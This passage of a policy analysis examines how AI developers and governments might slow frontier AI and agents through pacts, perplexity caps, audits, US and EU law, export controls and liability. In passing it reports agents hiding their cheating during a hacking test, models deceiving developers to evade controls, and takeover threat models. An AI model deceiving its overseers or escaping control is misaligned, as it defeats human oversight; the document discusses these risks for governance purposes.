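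Slowing research and withdrawing products would also affect businesses differently. According to Huxiu, Amodei said at Dreamforce that businesses had captured only 5 to 10 percent of the value that existing models could give them. They could therefore keep gaining for years even if models stopped improving. This is a good argument for pacing research, but it counts against withdrawing agents, because agents are one of the main ways for businesses to get the rest of that value.

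Defence is also a concern, because Amodei expects well-built AI to be among the best tools for protecting people from AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. Supplying agents only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, would not help the online shop with the tax fault. The shop would never be selected, and attackers could still download agents to use against it.

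The third concern is that authoritarian governments would take the lead in AI. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" partly for this reason. If one company stopped selling agents, it could contribute to this indirectly, by reducing the money available for American research and by sending some customers to Chinese open-weight models. Neither effect would be large if most of the customers and their money went to OpenAI and Google. The concern would be much more serious if the whole American industry slowed down.

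### The argument against racing

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reply to the idea that a country should race its rivals to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every mental task. They start with the usual case for racing, which rests on the belief that the winner could dominate everyone else, and then revise the values of the possible outcomes in two steps.

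| How a country values each outcome | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The danger makes a race between the two countries less worthwhile. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five possible catastrophes: a takeover by AI with harmful goals, misuse by whoever controls it, a war to stop a rival from getting it, a build-up of smaller shocks, and a gradual handover of power to machines. Technical safety research could prevent the takeover but would not be enough to prevent the other four. A race leaves less time both for that research and for new laws and treaties. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a more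 capable one replaces it.

Racing alone is less valuable because the lead it gives may be too small or too brief for the leader to dominate. A rival can steal the leader's model, train its own on that model's outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centres.

In the last row, a country no longer gains by racing if its rival holds back. If its rival races, it still does better by racing, getting 1 instead of 0. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do against a rival that is certain to race. They think that no rival is certain to race, and that one side's restraint makes the other considerably less likely to do so.

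The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, but taking them literally shows how much restraint would have to lower the chance that the rival races. If the rival races with probability p when the country races and q when it holds back, racing is worth 3 − 2p on average and holding back is worth 3 − 3q. Holding back is better only if q is less than two thirds of p. For example, if the rival would race 90 percent of the time when the country races, it would have to race less than 60 percent of the time when the country holds back.

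One AI company would struggle to change its rivals' behaviour that much. In Gan's model, when one company almost stopped, the other two cut their research share by less than a third. Governments have stronger means, such as treaties, inspections and sanctions, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely on these to make cooperation work. Their argument therefore supports an agreement much better than it supports a company acting alone.

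The AI Futures Project would pause first and negotiate afterwards. Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the United States is serious about a deal. Work would resume only if negotiations failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race to superintelligence regardless. Even then, Lifland argues, the United States should go as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China down. Lifland disagrees with Amodei largely about how long it will take to make AI safe, and expects it to take far longer than the American lead over China.

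A pause like this would restrict research and could leave today's agents on sale. It would also risk some of the American lead to send a signal that China might ignore. But if Lifland is right about the timescale, that lead is too short to make anyone safe anyway.

### Jensen Huang's dissent

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, was the most prominent opponent of slowing down in September 2026. "We don't need any new laws," he said at Dreamforce, on the stage where Amodei had just argued for pacing (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). Later that week, he urged companies to push forward "as fast as we can" in an interview carried by CBS News (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, 2026). Free Press Journal gives the rest of the sentence as "irrespective of anybody else".

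Huang sees safety as a matter of engineering. He told a summit in Scotland that if a product isn't ready, its maker should "just hold it back" (Betz, 2026, *Nvidia CEO draws line on AI safety after alarming incidents*). A week later he said that labs that can't run their experiments safely would have to shut down. *Nvidia CEO says 'we have to shut the labs down'* (Roach, 2026) adds that he did not oppose regulation in general and pointed to the civil and criminal liability that companies already face for rogue agents.

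Nvidia earns more when AI companies buy more chips, and Huang forecast at the same summit that its chip sales would double. Yet his position undermines the "someone else" argument. If every company must hold back a product that isn't ready, whatever its competitors do, then a company can't justify selling an unsafe agent by pointing out that a competitor sells one.

Huang and Amodei differ more over how bad the worst outcome could be. Dina (2026), in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, points out that Huang put the risk of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero only weeks after saying that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control. If Huang is right about the risk, liability may be enough, because courts can make a company pay for a stolen database or a double refund, though they could do nothing about an irreversible loss of human control.

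## What agreement between developers would hold?

Suppose only two companies can sell agents, and each decides whether to sell or hold back. The invented payoffs below combine each company's profits with the value it places on a safer world.

| | B holds back | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 6 |
| A sells | A gets 6, B gets 1 | A gets 3, B gets 3 |

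If B holds back, A gets 6 by selling and 4 by holding back. If B sells, A gets 3 by selling and 1 by holding back. Selling is better by 2 either way, and B faces the same choice. This is what economists call a prisoner's dilemma, because both sell and get 3 each, although each would get 4 if both held back.

An agreement can solve the problem if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. With a penalty of 3 for selling, a company that sells alone gets 3 instead of 6, and one that sells alongside its rival gets 0 instead of 3. Each company then does better by holding back, whatever its rival does. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, and both companies gain from the agreement because each gets 4 when both hold back, compared with 3 when both sell without an agreement.

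If an outside supplier, such as an open-weight developer, has not signed, the payoff from joint restraint falls from 4 to 2, because many of the two companies' customers go to the outsider and the world becomes only slightly safer. If the other payoffs stay the same, a company whose rival holds back can raise its payoff from 2 to 6 by selling, so the penalty must exceed 4 to prevent this. But even a larger penalty wouldn't make the companies want the agreement, because they get 3 each without it and only 2 with it.

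Without the outsider, the companies might not need a formal penalty. Suppose the payoffs are monthly, and that a company starts selling as soon as it notices its rival doing so. If the rival takes a month to notice, the cheating company gains 2, then loses 1 every month because both now get 3 instead of 4, so the gain is gone after two more months. A company that can cheat secretly for six months gains 12, and a year of renewed competition is needed to cancel that. Secrecy is a concern in Fudenberg and Koh's model for the same reason. Once the outsider arrives, the threat to resume selling deters neither company, since both would be better off if one of them carried it out.

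### Promises that depend on rivals

Two of the leading developers have safety policies that take their competitors' actions into account. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Under the April 2025 version, if OpenAI rigorously confirms that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements for that capability. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to prove that they are stronger.

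Fortune (2025) reports that the clause drew criticism. The clause's test of overall risk is close to the substitution objection, because a second dangerous model adds less risk when people can already get the first. OpenAI must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, but that minimum may be low. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 8 out of 10 and a competitor released a similar model with a score of 3, OpenAI could in principle go down to 4. If the competitor's model were open-weight, the low minimum could be permanent, because the developer couldn't recall the model.

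In an early version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up. The promise did not depend on what competitors did, and Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. According to Semafor, one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

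Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before they ended. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, no single company could put some of the strictest safeguards in place. The research institute RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

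Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise because of consequences it expected.

The old promise was also easy to change. Anthropic's board can revise the policy after consulting the company's trust, so the main consequence of dropping the promise was embarrassment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that the company was basically giving up on hard commitments, but he prefers that it do so openly rather than quietly break a promise later.

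Anthropic replaced the old promise with three that depend on competitors. In these promises, a "highly capable" model is one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one whose contribution to research dramatically speeds up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses its lead |
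| All competitors with highly capable models can argue strongly that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their safety, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises applies when a close competitor has poor safeguards, which is when a company is under the most pressure to keep selling. Anthropic writes that it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, and it did delay a training run in November. But a rival deciding whether to hold back can't rely on a promise only to consider pausing.

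The second promise is more useful for an agreement because it amounts to "we will be careful if everyone else is". If every frontier developer adopted it, each company's caution would give the others a reason to be cautious. But it takes effect only when Anthropic has strong evidence about all of its competitors, and the company admits that it will often lack that evidence.

Neither company's clause is about selling agents, though OpenAI's framework applies to agents it uses only internally if they substantially advance what AI can do.

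### The employees' letter and the White House Accord

In late July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* gives an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic (9.8 percent of its staff), 350 from OpenAI (3.3 percent) and 199 from Google (1.9 percent). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously absent.

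The employees said that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, which is much the same problem as in the two-company game. They asked the US government to back international work on the technical tools and institutions that a deliberate slowdown would require, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. People who disagreed about whether a slowdown was already necessary could therefore sign the same text. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the wording badly understated the danger. Mowshowitz agreed that it was soft, but thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

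The letter is about automated AI research and doesn't mention agents. Agents would carry out much of that research inside the companies, so the letter has more to do with how companies use agents internally than with selling them.

On September 29, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, names the business signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

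1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and ensure that models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
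4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from all of the others.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", and Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast companies develop AI. The signatories accepted only that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

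The audits could still make individual models safer, but they would do less to reassure competitors, because the auditors report to the company's own board. In the two-company game, A would have to trust B's board to reveal that B was cheating, and B would face no penalty for cheating.

Mascellino's account of the terms mentions models but never agents, although a model can hack a system by itself only when it runs as an agent. Those terms don't stop a company from selling agents. On the day of the signing, OpenAI presented products designed to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant.

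### A limit based on perplexity

In November Pachocki proposed what the accord lacked, a limit on capability that developers would agree not to cross. The limit would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A language model reads one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. For a text of n tokens,

log-perplexity = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ),

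where each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers also call this number the loss. It falls as predictions improve. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69.

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports a loss on this code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, so the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent. OpenAI's models began to solve open mathematical problems when the loss fell to about 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47 percent. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 percent.

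Pachocki, quoted in Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, suggests that developers agree not to pass a first limit until they are much better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitoring of a model's written reasoning. A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a cap on computing power because perplexity also reflects better training methods, so a METR employee quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers it much better than computing power alone.

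Comparing companies is difficult, however. Suppose two models each give the word "discount" a probability of 25 percent. If one model treats the word as a single token, its loss is 1.39 per token. If the other splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 50 percent, its loss is 0.69 per token. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would appear closer to any common limit. Kaplan (2026) replied with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but the companies had measured their models on different code.

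In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think an outside body could fairly easily create a shared test, but they worry more about cheating. A company could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. Because the model would give Z a probability of zero, its perplexity would be infinite on any text that contained the letter. It would therefore meet any minimum perplexity the agreement set. Auditors would notice this trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the company's training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to reveal hidden abilities.

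A cap on perplexity would also leave the later stages of training unrestricted. Using Kaplan's figures, The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. The difference in scores came from training after the stage that perplexity measures. Kaplan warns that a cap on the first stage alone would lead companies to do more trial-and-error training, which "may be a more dangerous path". This is a serious weakness if the cap is meant to restrain agents, since Bengio suspects that this kind of training gives them unwanted goals.

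Advances that companies discover but don't use would also build up. Someone could steal them, or a company could abandon the limit and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help if a reasonable third party judged whether companies were complying, though Pachocki did not name one. They would favour it much more if it also limited the build-up of unused advances.

### What inspectors would have to see

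In the two-company game, a penalty just above 2 is enough to deter cheating only if inspectors catch every breach. If they catch half of breaches, the penalty must exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it must exceed 20. With the outside supplier, these last two figures double to 8 and 40.

A company's rivals could easily check whether it sells a finished agent by looking at its website or buying a subscription. They could not see whether its customers were running agents on a model sold for answering questions. An inspector could look for this in the company's records of customer requests, where a long series of commands sent seconds apart would suggest an agent scaffold. The inspector would also have to protect customers' private code and messages.

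Outsiders can see almost nothing of how a company uses its own agents internally or how fast its research is moving. Evaluators embedded in the company could observe both. To check a limit on research, they would need to know which models the company is training, how it divides its computing power, and what its agents are doing. They would also need to speak to staff without a manager present, since employees may know about a project missing from the records.

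Anthropic has begun to plan some of what an evaluator would need to check an agreement. Its policy includes a goal of keeping central records of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for problems. Anthropic also shares complete versions of its risk reports with at least 200 employees, any of whom could notice a false statement. When outside experts review a report, they publish their findings and can say whether Anthropic removed too much from the public version. But these employees and experts are reviewing documents that Anthropic writes, and an evaluator checking an agreement would need to see the underlying records.

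The METR and Redwood investigation at OpenAI suggests further requirements. The company decided what the investigators could cover, and they had to rely on AI to read records too long for people. A pact would have to fix the evaluators' access in advance, so that no company could narrow it after an accident. Evaluators would also need permission to report a breach to the other signatories, and they should read the records with tools that do not come from the company under inspection. A common fund could pay them, which would partly answer Karpf's concern that companies might win them over with well-paid jobs. Barring them from joining a signatory for a few years would help further.

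### What US competition law allows

Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, warned that coordinating a slowdown would raise antitrust issues. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or cut output, as illegal regardless of any benefits. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to stop selling agents, customers could argue that the companies had agreed to cut output. Customers who won in court could collect three times their losses.

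A safety motive might not protect the companies under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public. The Court refused to consider whether competition was harmful in this case, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies could argue that agents endanger people who never bought one, but they might still lose.

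The president's support would not protect them either. In 1940 the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise its price. The companies said government officials had known about and approved the scheme. The Court held that informal approval gave no immunity and that only Congress could grant it.

Competitors have more freedom to cooperate on making their products safe. Courts usually weigh the benefits of joint technical standards against their harm to competition. Companies can generally share information about attacks and failures if they leave out prices and release plans, and they may jointly ask the government for a law. Much of the White House Accord is this kind of cooperation.

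A company may also hold back on its own, because this part of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements. Anthropic's promises about competitors therefore carry less legal risk than a contract with the same terms. But if a company publicly offered to stop selling agents as soon as its rivals did, regulators might treat the offer as an invitation to collude.

The companies would probably need permission from Congress to make a binding pact. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out certain voluntary agreements under government supervision. Congress wrote the Act for national defence and emergencies, so opponents would probably challenge its use to stop the sale of coding agents. The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge an agreement, but customers could still sue.

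### Terms for a pact on agents

A pact would first have to define what the companies may not sell. It could use the criteria of Staufer and colleagues, which cover systems that can make at least three tool calls without step-by-step instructions and can change things on a computer. These criteria are easy to check, but a pact based on them would also ban an agent that fixes the tax fault in five minutes. An exception for agents that ask before every change would allow such uses, but Claude Code's users approved 97 percent of requests, so the exception might make agents slower without making them much safer. A better definition would focus on the agents most likely to do serious harm, such as those built on models above an agreed level of hacking ability.

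The pact would have to cover access to models as well as finished products, or Cursor and others could keep selling agents that run on those models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would need to apply the same rule in their marketplaces, but of the three, only Google signed the White House Accord. The signatories would also have to accept limits on their internal use of agents. Otherwise a company could run its own agents on the computing power its customers no longer use, and its rivals would fear it was secretly getting ahead.

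The pact could take effect only once every frontier developer has signed, so that no company has to go first and receive the payoff of 1 for holding back alone. Each could also pay a deposit that it would lose if an independent panel found a breach. If agents account for about $37 billion of Anthropic's yearly sales, the low estimate for a full ban, they earn it about $5.6 billion a year in profit at its 15 percent operating margin. If the panel caught half of all breaches, the deposit would have to exceed $11 billion to offset one year of that profit. It would have to be larger still because a lone seller would also win its rivals' customers.

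The pact's length may be its most important term. Open-weight models are about three months behind in general ability and four to seven months behind in hacking, so a company that delays its newest agents faces few outside substitutes at first. Suppose the payoff from joint restraint starts at 4 and falls steadily to 2 over four months as open-weight developers catch up. It reaches 3 after two months, and from then on both companies would rather sell. With these invented numbers, they would keep a two-month delay for each new generation of agents, but not a permanent ban. They could use each delay to test the agents and give defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A longer delay would work only if outside suppliers also held back, and a contract among American companies can't force them to.

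## Which laws could bind every supplier, including open models and developers abroad?

A law can bind companies that would never sign a pact. It also avoids the antitrust problem, because a company that obeys a statute isn't conspiring with its competitors. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed rules for frontier developers, and Congress is considering a national bill. The American rules mostly require companies to study the dangers of their models and report what they find, so a company can comply and still sell very autonomous agents.

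### What the laws require now

*California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning. Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

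SB 53 also covers internal use. The framework must address the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company, and large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their internal risk assessments, normally every three months. But the law sets no safety standard. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks. A company whose framework let agents work unsupervised for a week could comply by publishing that policy and following it.

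New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that amendments signed in March brought it close to California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a statement about their ownership and contacts and pay a share of the regulator's costs. This requirement resembles a licence, but the regulator doesn't decide whether the model is safe.

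Illinois is the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification. The audits start in 2028 under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Auditors must receive all the materials they reasonably need, and their pay can't depend on what they find. They check whether the developer has complied with the law, but don't judge whether its agents are safe enough to sell.

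The fines are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine in Illinois at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, the same as in New York. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

The main federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would go further. Two Republican congressmen, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed it on July 23, 2026, and its cosponsors include a Democrat, Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would require "large" developers, those with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, to publish frameworks and hire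 auditors. "Very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also face assessors licensed by the Commerce Department.

These assessors would judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is a safety standard, but a loose one, because a company could use large promised benefits to justify a large risk. An assessor could lose its licence if models it had verified failed the standard, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

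Congress has been slow to act on AI bills. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. Lawmakers also disagree about whether a federal law should replace state laws. A June draft would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas.

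The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3 percent would be about $2 billion.

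The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, considering factors such as the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. But the Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market, so it may not cover agents that a company uses only internally.

| Law | Whom it mainly binds | Internal use | Main duties | Does it limit autonomy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
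| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Covered | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | The same | Covered | The same, plus a filing with the regulator | No |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 2027 | The same | Covered | The same, plus yearly audits | No |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Two groups, by revenue and AI spending | Covered | Frameworks and audits; licensed assessors for the largest | Only if assessors find the risk too high |
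| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk on the EU market | Largely exempt before release | Test, reduce risks, report incidents | Not directly, but the Commission can have a model withdrawn |

None of the American laws would cover an agent that refunds the shop's customers twice, because the harm is far too small. Even the attack on Hugging Face might not have been reportable under California's SB 53, which counts loss of control as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is physically injured. Another clause covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents were trying to hide their cheating during a hacking test, so lawyers could argue over nearly every part of that clause. The FRONTIER Act would make any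 loss of control of a frontier model reportable.

The state laws partly rule out the substitution objection. They exclude risks from information that people can already find elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't a foundation model. A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer by pointing out that GLM-5.3 gives the same one. The FRONTIER Act contains the same exclusion, but it also counts help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", which might allow that excuse.

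### How Washington switched off a model

The government relied on export controls, not any of these laws, when it made Anthropic suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Export controls normally apply to goods and technical information that leave the country. In a letter analysed in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to the two models. The department can impose such a requirement on one company by private letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. It has done so fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, according to Just Security.

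The legal dispute is about whether using a model counts as exporting it. Suppose a French engineer in Chicago asks Fable to repair the tax fault. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. Giving the engineer the model's parameters would probably be a release, but the engineer only sends text to the model and receives text back.

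The department's earlier decisions weaken its case. It explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. It could reply that foreigners can copy a model through distillation, but the rules don't treat giving a foreigner a finished program as this kind of export, even though a programmer can, with difficulty, work backwards from the program to its source code. The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but covered foreign nationals from every country.

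In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) finds the legal basis more plausible. Export rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's instructions for a cyberattack. That reading would justify blocking particular answers more easily than banning all foreign access. Rozenshtein also notes that the House passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered software that foreigners use over the internet.

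The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23. A week later the department withdrew the controls after reassessing the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The courts may therefore never decide whether the order was lawful, but the government had been able to withdraw a closed model worldwide within hours.

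The government could not have done the same to an open-weight model. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints that let officials track goods by serial number. A closed model has a similar chokepoint because it runs on servers that its developer can switch off. Published weights have no such chokepoint, and US export rules also exempt software that is already widely available. Export controls, the government's fastest tool, are therefore most effective against closed models, which tend to have the strongest safeguards.

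The order also shows the drawback of binding only one company. Anthropic bore the losses while comparable models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, stayed on sale. Rozenshtein wrote at the time that officials reportedly had no plans for similar controls on those models, though officials later asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 as well.

Anthropic doubts that any developer can yet prevent every narrow way around its safeguards, so extending the order to everyone and banning models for such flaws would have stopped nearly all new releases. A common rule would have to specify how serious a flaw must be to justify a ban. Rozenshtein concludes that Congress should set standards and a process if the government wants to switch models on and off. Amodei had called for a similar power, with protection against political favouritism, days before the letter arrived.

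### Licences

Under a licensing law, nobody could sell an agent above a certain level of autonomy or risk without permission. A licence based on autonomy alone would be difficult to enforce, because a customer can make an agent more autonomous by changing its scaffold. Basing the licence on what an agent can do and what it can access would make more sense. An agent that repairs the tax fault in a test copy of the shop's software might need no licence. One that can pay refunds might need a spending limit, and one built on a model that can break into well-defended computers might need a regulator's approval before release.

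Foreign sellers without an American office could ignore the law. Regulators would notice the larger ones by buying subscriptions and checking app stores, and could then tell payment companies and cloud providers to stop serving them. Developers could also keep their models just below the threshold. A common estimate of the computing needed for training is

calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens.

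Training a model on 40 trillion tokens, with 50 billion of its parameters used for each token, takes about 6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (4 × 10¹³), or 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations. That is above the EU's threshold but only about an eighth of the American one. As training methods improve, more capable models will fall below the same threshold, but under the FRONTIER Act the Commerce Department could only raise the Act's threshold, not lower it.

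A licence based on tests of a model's abilities would avoid this problem, but only for models that the regulator knows about. It would also need good tests. Anthropic had difficulty telling when its own models had crossed a danger threshold, which suggests that such tests don't yet exist for every risk.

### Liability

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so regulators don't have to decide in advance which agents are dangerous. Suppose a safeguard costs $3 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It prevents an average of $5 million in harm a year, so a company that expects to pay for all of the harm will buy it. If the company expects victims to win compensation only half the time, the safeguard saves it $2.5 million, which is less than the safeguard costs. If the company has only $200 million in assets, it can't pay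 more than that, so the safeguard saves it just $1 million even if victims always win.

Liability therefore works best against rich companies whose victims can identify them. Small companies and anonymous users can often escape it. Regulators and courts would learn of harm through lawsuits and incident reports, but victims may not know that an agent was involved, or may decide not to sue. Commenters on a post by the AI Futures Project discussed mandatory insurance as a remedy. One cited a proposal for an insurer, owned jointly by AI companies, that would also enforce safety standards. Insurance would provide money for victims, and premiums would give companies a reason to be careful before anything went wrong.

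Courts would also have to divide the blame. If the shop's agent pays every customer twice, the cause could be the model, the scaffold or the programmer who gave the agent access to the bank account. Amodei wants each party to pay according to its fault, and doesn't want compliance with AI laws to protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees but thinks liability isn't enough by itself. New York's law leaves existing liability in place but doesn't give victims a new right to sue.

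### Limits on computing power for research

A cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, such as the 15 percent cap Larsen and Dean studied, would restrict their internal agents, which the sales-based measures don't cover. It would not affect agents already on sale.

Companies could try to evade a cap by describing research as customer service. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power and reports using 15 for research, 25 for safety and other permitted work, and 60 for customers. If its bills show that customers bought only enough tokens to occupy 45 units, an auditor will ask about the other 15. Disguising capability research as safety research would be easier, since the two often use the same methods, and only someone who could read the code and talk to staff would be likely to notice. A company could also rent chips abroad through another firm, though embedded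 evaluators would probably notice the payments and the large flows of data.

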